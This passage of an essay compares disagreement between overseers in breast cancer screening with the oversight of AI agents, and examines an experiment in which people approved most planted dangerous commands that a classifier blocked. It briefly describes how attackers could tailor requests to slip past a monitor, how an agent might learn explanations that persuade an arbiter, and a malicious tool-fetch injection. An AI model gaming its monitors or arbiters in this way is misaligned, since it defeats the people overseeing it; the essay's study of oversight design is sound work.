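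A compromise is to have the arbiter judge the case alone, record a provisional verdict, and only then see what the others decided. The arbiter can still use the earlier verdicts, and the operator can check how often they change the arbiter's mind and whether the changes are improvements.

### A third vote or a discussion

Screening programmes settle disputes in two main ways. In the English trial from which Cooper and colleagues took their data, 13 centres used a third reader and 33 used a group discussion. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) permits both.

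A third reader who decides alone in effect casts the deciding vote. If the three readers discuss the case instead, the original two can point out things the others missed, such as an earlier mammogram that already showed the same shadow. A reader can then change their mind for a good reason, which a vote doesn't allow. But the more senior or confident reader may prevail without being right, and the readers' opinions are no longer independent once they have talked.

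The European Commission's review pooled programmes that used a third reader, a discussion or a mixture, so it cannot show which method is better. For AI overseers, the equivalent of a discussion is letting models read each other's reasons, which helped in one of the earlier experiments and hurt in another. A designer can compare a third reader with a discussion by running both on the same disputed cases with known answers.

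Discussion seems most useful when the overseers had different information, since they can share it. If they interpreted the same facts differently, a third opinion may help more.

### Cancers that nobody disputed

Neither method can help when both readers miss a cancer, because the case never reaches an arbiter. Public Health England notes that an arbitrator can reduce needless recalls but "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". Both readers had passed 735 (81%) of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian study. The 117 that followed a dismissal at consensus are much easier to study, but they made up only 13% of the total.

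More careful arbitration would not affect those 735. Finding them requires an overseer that notices different things, and several programmes have tried using AI for this.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, describe GEMINI, a study in north-east Scotland. Two people read each woman's mammograms as usual and settled any disputes without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended one, the case went to a further human review. Among 10,889 women, this happened 1,345 times. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 whom routine screening had found.

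Of the 11 cancers that the extra reviews caught, arbiters had already dismissed four in ordinary arbitration, and the other seven had never reached an arbiter. Although 63% of the extra reviews took 30 seconds or less, the scheme raised recalls by 11.3% and human readings by 6%. The extra work stayed this small because the AI flagged only about one in eight of the women the usual process had passed.

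### When only the AI raises a flag

The GEMINI reviewers dismissed 96% of the flags that only the AI had raised. Their most common reason, given in 54% of dismissals, was that the suspicious area had not changed since the previous mammogram. In another 30%, they thought the area looked benign.

Radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with almost 55,000 women, were similarly reluctant. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 4.6% of the women only the AI had flagged, but 14.2% of those only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after only the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist did.

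These figures may not show that the radiologists trusted the AI too little, because the radiologists may have recalled only the most obvious of its cases, which would make its flags look better than they were. In a fairer comparison that counts every flag, about 1.0% of AI-only flags led to a cancer diagnosis (22% of the 4.6% recalled), against 0.5% of flags from a single radiologist. The AI's flags were therefore at least as productive, even though radiologists acted on them a third as often. The trial's researchers add that the AI may respond to signs that people find hard to see, so a low recall rate does not prove mistrust.

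German radiologists accepted AI flags far more often in PRAIM, a study of routine screening at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes its "safety net", which worked much like the compromise above. A radiologist first read the mammogram without any AI alert. If the radiologist judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area of concern and the radiologist could reconsider.

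The alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times and rejected it 1,156 times. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

| Study | Recalled after the AI's flag | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 4.1% | 20% | 0.8 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| PRAIM | 24% | 38% | 9.1 |

PRAIM's alerts were probably more persuasive because they were much rarer. The designers set the threshold so the safety net would select only about 1.5% of examinations. An AI overseer with a higher threshold misses more problems, but people may take its remaining flags more seriously.

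PRAIM also shows why radiologists needed to check the examinations that the AI passed. The software labelled 59% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, but radiologists found 20 cancers among them. Women were not randomly assigned to AI-supported reading, because the radiologists chose when to use it, but the 204 and 20 are direct counts of the results of each kind of disagreement.

None of these three studies yet shows how many of the rejected AI flags were correct. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it used old mammograms from 45,602 women in London and had records of who developed cancer over the following 39 months. The researchers replaced the second human reader with an AI system from Google and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate as they normally would.

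The arbiters correctly overruled the AI 2,307 of the 3,124 times it flagged a woman without cancer. They also overruled 93 of its correct flags, about one for every 25 false alarms they removed. Most of the 93 were cancers that the original screening had missed, of which 28 appeared as interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening.

Before arbitration, the AI seemed able to find interval cancers much earlier. Either the AI or the first human reader flagged 32.4% of them, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the AI's advantage.

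Some of the lost flags may have been of little use. Experts knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. Such a flag counted as correct in the study but gave the arbiter no good reason to agree. In the other 48, the AI had found at least one cancer, though it often also marked harmless areas.

Arbiters could also see earlier mammograms, which this AI did not use. Three quarters of the wrongly dismissed women had them, compared with about half of the cases that went to arbitration after an AI reading. An arbiter who saw no change since the last screening had a sensible but misleading reason to dismiss the flag. Warren and colleagues suggest giving the AI access to earlier images, making its output easier to understand, or sending its most confident flags to recall without arbitration.

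Replacing the second reader cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, and accuracy after arbitration was about the same as with two people. But at the centre that arbitrated only disputes, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. A designer who replaces an expensive overseer with a cheap one should plan for the extra disputes, especially if only senior staff can settle them.

The clearest test of AI in screening is a randomised trial that measures interval cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to choose between one and two human readers and to mark suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show whether a different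 rule for disputes would have done better.

### Tumours do not adapt

Much of this evidence should carry over to AI oversight. Harm is rare in both settings, so arbiters spend most of their time on false alarms. In the London study, 93% of arbitrated cases involved no cancer. Overseers who see each other's verdicts may also agree too readily, and an arbiter cannot correct a miss that nobody disputed.

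Unlike the tumours that radiologists assess, attackers can adapt to past decisions. An attacker who discovers that arbiters usually dismiss one filter's flags can design requests that only that filter will catch. An AI agent could also learn during training which explanations persuade an arbiter. The share of disputed cases that turn out to be harmful could then rise quickly, and an arbiter relying on old experience would dismiss too many of them.

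Mammograms are more stable, but not perfectly so. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an upgrade to X-ray software changed an AI reader's performance.

Overseers of AI agents also have less time to get a third opinion than radiologists, who can hold a disputed mammogram for a meeting. A disputed command stops the agent until someone answers, so human arbitration is easier to justify for an irreversible deletion than for each of the hundreds of smaller actions in a session.

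The greatest difference from cancer screening is that people overseeing AI systems often never find out whether a decision was right. When a woman is recalled after screening, further tests usually show within weeks whether she has cancer, and if screening missed a cancer, a later diagnosis may reveal the mistake. But when an overseer blocks an AI system's command, nobody sees what it would have done, and if overseers wrongly allow one, the user may notice a deleted folder but not a copied password or a subtle flaw in a program.

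Public Health England recommends that arbitrators regularly review interval cancers along with their own and their team's results. Few people who approve an agent's actions get comparable feedback. Operators could provide some by running blocked commands in a disposable copy of the system, as Wu and colleagues did with agents' commands. They could also check a random sample of passed actions for damage a month later, including undisputed actions to avoid verification bias.

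## Whether a human should have the last word

Many layered systems put a person at the top. When the AI overseers cannot settle a case, or keep blocking the agent, somebody has to look at it and decide. The usual argument for this arrangement has three premises:

1. A person costs more per case than any other overseer.
2. The overseer that costs the most is the most accurate.
3. The most accurate overseer should decide.

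People are the most expensive overseers in nearly every system described so far. It is also roughly true that the better overseer should decide, at least when the cost ratio is in the middle range, where the overseer with the higher odds ratio should win. The claim that more expensive overseers are more accurate is the weak point, and an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 bears directly on it.

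### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Auto mode's classifier then judged the same commands.

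The testers stopped 143 of the commands and the classifier stopped 937, including 137 that both stopped. The classifier caught 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers caught 6 that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refuses** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approves** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

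From these we can work out how many dangerous commands each rule would have stopped.

| Rule | What the person can do | Commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides | Block or release anything | 143 (13.6%) |
| Both flags needed | Release what the classifier blocks | 137 (13.0%) |
| Classifier decides | Nothing | 937 (89.0%) |
| Either flag blocks | Block what the classifier allows | 943 (89.6%) |

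Giving people the last word can therefore mean two things, with very different results. If they are allowed to release commands the classifier blocks, the system loses 800 of its 937 correct blocks and does slightly worse than people alone. If they are only allowed to add blocks, the system gains six correct blocks, but someone has to read every command.

The figure of 137 is based on the assumption that people would judge a blocked command just as they judged an ordinary prompt. The testers did not see the classifier's verdict. A warning that the classifier had blocked the command would probably have made some of them check it more carefully, so the real loss might be smaller.

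People were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed, which is where their review mattered most. They refused only 5% of those commands, compared with 15% of the ones it caught.

### The fifty-first prompt

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but about 5% of the time when they met it after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. But the fall is what we would expect from review fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts that nearly always turn out to be harmless.

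Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those approvals are presumably correct, since most commands are safe, but an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose people refuse 3% of harmless commands and, like the testers, 13.6% of dangerous ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 86.4/97, or 0.89. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a person's approval lowers the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.9%. With the catch rate seen after 50 prompts, an approval hardly changes the chance of danger.

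Tired reviewers can also use their authority to turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

### What the study leaves open

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers had nothing at stake, because the code was not theirs and no real project could be harmed. A developer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

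Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, where "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This is consistent with the experiment, but people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also has the selection problem described earlier.

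The experiment's most important gap is that it has no matching false-alarm rate, so an overseer that blocked everything would have scored 1,053 out of 1,053. The study can show that people missed far more than the classifier did, but it isn't enough by itself to choose a rule.

We can roughly estimate what is missing using figures from elsewhere. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and that people refuse 3% of harmless actions. Letting people block actions that the classifier allowed would catch about 0.6 more harmful actions and cause up to 297 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a harmful action is more than about 520 times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the reviewers' time.

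Whether people should have the power to release blocked actions also depends on the classifier's false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's earlier test on staff sessions, it was 0.4%, which would mean about 40 false alarms here. People would release about 38 of those, but also about 76 harmful actions that the classifier had correctly blocked. This would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than half as bad as a false alarm. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, it would be worthwhile even if a miss were up to about 50 times as bad. So even a poor reviewer can be right to overrule an alarm when harm is rare enough. These estimates combine tests of different people and different versions of the classifier, so they only indicate the rough size of the trade-off.

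### Do rare questions get better answers?

Auto mode still hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. Some of the most suspicious sessions therefore go to a human, the overseer that did so badly in the experiment.

One defence of giving a human the last word is that people answer better when the system seldom asks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so work that used to produce 50 prompts would now produce five or six. But less frequent prompting can't be the whole defence, because even the testers who were still fresh missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

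A better defence is that three blocks in a row are a warning. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors were independent, it would block three harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million tries. So either the agent is attempting something dangerous, or it is rephrasing one harmless command and the classifier is making the same mistake each time. The user knows what they asked for and may be able to tell which.

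Some evidence suggests that people take certain questions more seriously than others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. German radiologists accepted rare AI alerts far more often than radiologists elsewhere accepted common ones. But users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a plan in ordinary English is easier to judge than a shell command. Neither comparison measures how many dangerous commands people would stop after a handover. An operator could measure this by planting harmless imitations of dangerous commands at that point.

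Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people respond to a stream of routine prompts, a different task from sitting down to check a single database migration.

### When people overrule algorithms

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

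Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, giving people the final decision made results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

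One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Person decides after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, people changed the AI's answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, by four cases in every 100. In the bird task, they corrected more answers than they made wrong, by 17 cases in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, giving a person the last word would probably work badly at the permission prompt, where the person is much the weaker judge.

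Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. But the results varied widely, and all came from experiments published before July 2023, so they don't cover today's models. They also leave out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone.

Studies outside the laboratory have found similar problems. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often hired against a job test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled the algorithm, nine judges in ten did worse than it would have, but the rest did better. An operator with enough records could therefore give the power to overrule only to the individuals who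 have used it well, rather than to everyone with the same job title.

People can still add information without having the last word. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and AI systems made different errors. The groups pooled their diagnoses, which is closer to voting than to letting a human make the final decision.

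### Two opposite orders over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-warning system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate, so if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend.

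BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The warning systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the order to climb; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
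| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's system orders a steeper climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had followed the machine and the Tupolev's crew had followed the human, so both aircraft descended.

The planes collided about 1,100 feet below the altitude at which they had been flying. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would probably have passed safely beneath it. If both crews had obeyed their warning systems, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. They collided because the crews acted on conflicting orders, either of which might have worked if nobody had acted on the other.

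The controller did not know what the warning systems had ordered. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. The crews' instructions also did not settle whether to follow the controller or the automatic warning. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, had favoured the automatic warning in its guidance since 1997, according to its *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority, and the BFU listed contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

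The same kind of conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that the organisation then strengthened its rules because a controller may not know that a collision warning has sounded, and because a crew that manoeuvres against its warning undoes the coordination between the aircraft. ICAO's amended *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* require pilots to follow the warning even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about a stall, a sudden change in wind or the ground take priority over collision warnings.

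The rule puts a machine's advice above the controller's, but the same procedures preserve the pilot's "best judgement and full authority" in avoiding a collision. This is more precise than asking whether humans or machines should have the last word, because it ranks sources of advice for one kind of emergency and names the person who must act.

AI agents could face a similar problem. Suppose two agents are moving customer records from one database to another. If a person orders the first agent to undo the transfer while an automatic monitor orders the second to finish it, the records could disappear from both databases. Either order might be safe if both agents followed it. The comparison is limited because a collision-warning system has a narrow, well-defined task and only seconds to do it, while an overseer of agents must judge much vaguer harms but can usually wait.

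### Authority without greater accuracy

Even if people are often the less accurate overseers, there may be other reasons to give them authority, such as accountability. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, somebody should have to explain why and put it right, and a classifier cannot do that. Similarly, an aircraft's pilot remains responsible for avoiding a collision, whatever the warning system indicates.

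Holding a person responsible does little good if they could not realistically have prevented the harm. A user who approves the fifty-first prompt without reading it gives the company someone to blame but does not make the command safer. The BFU listed among the causes of the Überlingen collision that managers had for years tolerated a single controller working at night. It may make more sense to hold someone accountable for choosing the rule that settles disagreements. An operator who decides that the classifier's verdict should stand can answer for that decision, and for checking how well it works, without approving each command.

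People have a stronger claim to the last word on questions of value. A classifier may estimate the chance that a deletion will cause a loss, but it can't determine how bad the loss would be or how much delay is worth accepting to avoid it. Someone has to decide how to weigh loss against delay, and they can do so in advance for a whole class of actions.

Some choices should be left to a person, case by case. In the disk-space example, the folder belongs to the programmer, and whether deleting it is harmful depends partly on whether the programmer wants to keep it. If they understand what it holds and still want it gone, an overseer should not keep blocking the deletion. The programmer has a weaker claim to decide when the folder belongs to a colleague, or when the command would publish an employer's secrets. Auto mode fits this distinction, since it refuses to send secrets outside on the user's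 word.

Respecting a person's choice will sometimes mean accepting a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that European law may reflect a decision to protect human autonomy despite occasional human error. They also point out that if an official overrules a correct AI recommendation, the applicant may be the one who suffers.

The last common reason is that people may cope better with unfamiliar cases. A classifier can fail badly on an attack unlike any its developers anticipated, and several AI overseers may fail on it together. A person might notice that something is odd without being able to name the rule it breaks. Anthropic's experiment offers little support for this, since people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. But those commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about how well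 people spot new kinds of danger.

A person would also see nothing wrong in some unfamiliar attacks. Simon Willison, a software developer who accepts that constant approvals don't keep people safe, describes instructions that tell an agent to fetch some files before running a project's tests. The tool that fetches them is malicious and steals the user's data. Someone reading that command in a permission prompt would have no more information than the classifier.

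The argument from unfamiliar cases is more convincing as a reason to give humans a larger power, the power to stop the whole system and change it. If the agent and its AI overseers shared a flaw, or were working against their users, no vote among them would reveal it. Someone outside the system would need to be able to shut it down, investigate, and replace the overseers. That person doesn't have to judge shell commands better than a classifier does, and would have little time to investigate if they had to approve hundreds of commands a day.

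### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The risk class depends on how a system is used, so an agent that ranked job applicants would probably be high-risk, while a coding agent clearing a disk probably would not. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission, adding a human reviewer does not change the class.

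Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

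These are powers to intervene. The article does not require a person to approve every decision, and it does not state that human judgement is more accurate. A company could let an AI overseer settle most cases and still comply, as long as people could intervene effectively. A system whose verdicts nobody could reverse would be much harder to defend.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera's footage against a list of names. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The reason, according to Recital 73 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), is the serious consequences of a wrong match.

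The system acts only if all three overseers flag the match, so either person can dismiss the alarm. Suppose each person would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and wrongly reject 5% of true ones. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1% of false matches, but at least one would reject almost 10% of true ones. Requiring both people to agree, as the law does, therefore leads to fewer false accusations but more missed matches. The reduction in false accusations is smaller if the two people tend to make the same errors.

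The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU postponed both dates through an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026.

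When the duties do apply, it may be difficult to show that oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act makes the system's provider responsible for enabling people to stay aware of automation bias. But much of the bias comes from workload and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls. That organisation must assign competent people to the job, but even competent people get tired. Providers may also assume that displaying a notice is enough to keep people aware of the bias.

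*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. The permission prompts in Anthropic's study might well have passed a checklist, since the testers could read each command and refuse it. The problem emerged only when the researchers planted a dangerous command and 910 of the 1,053 testers approved it.
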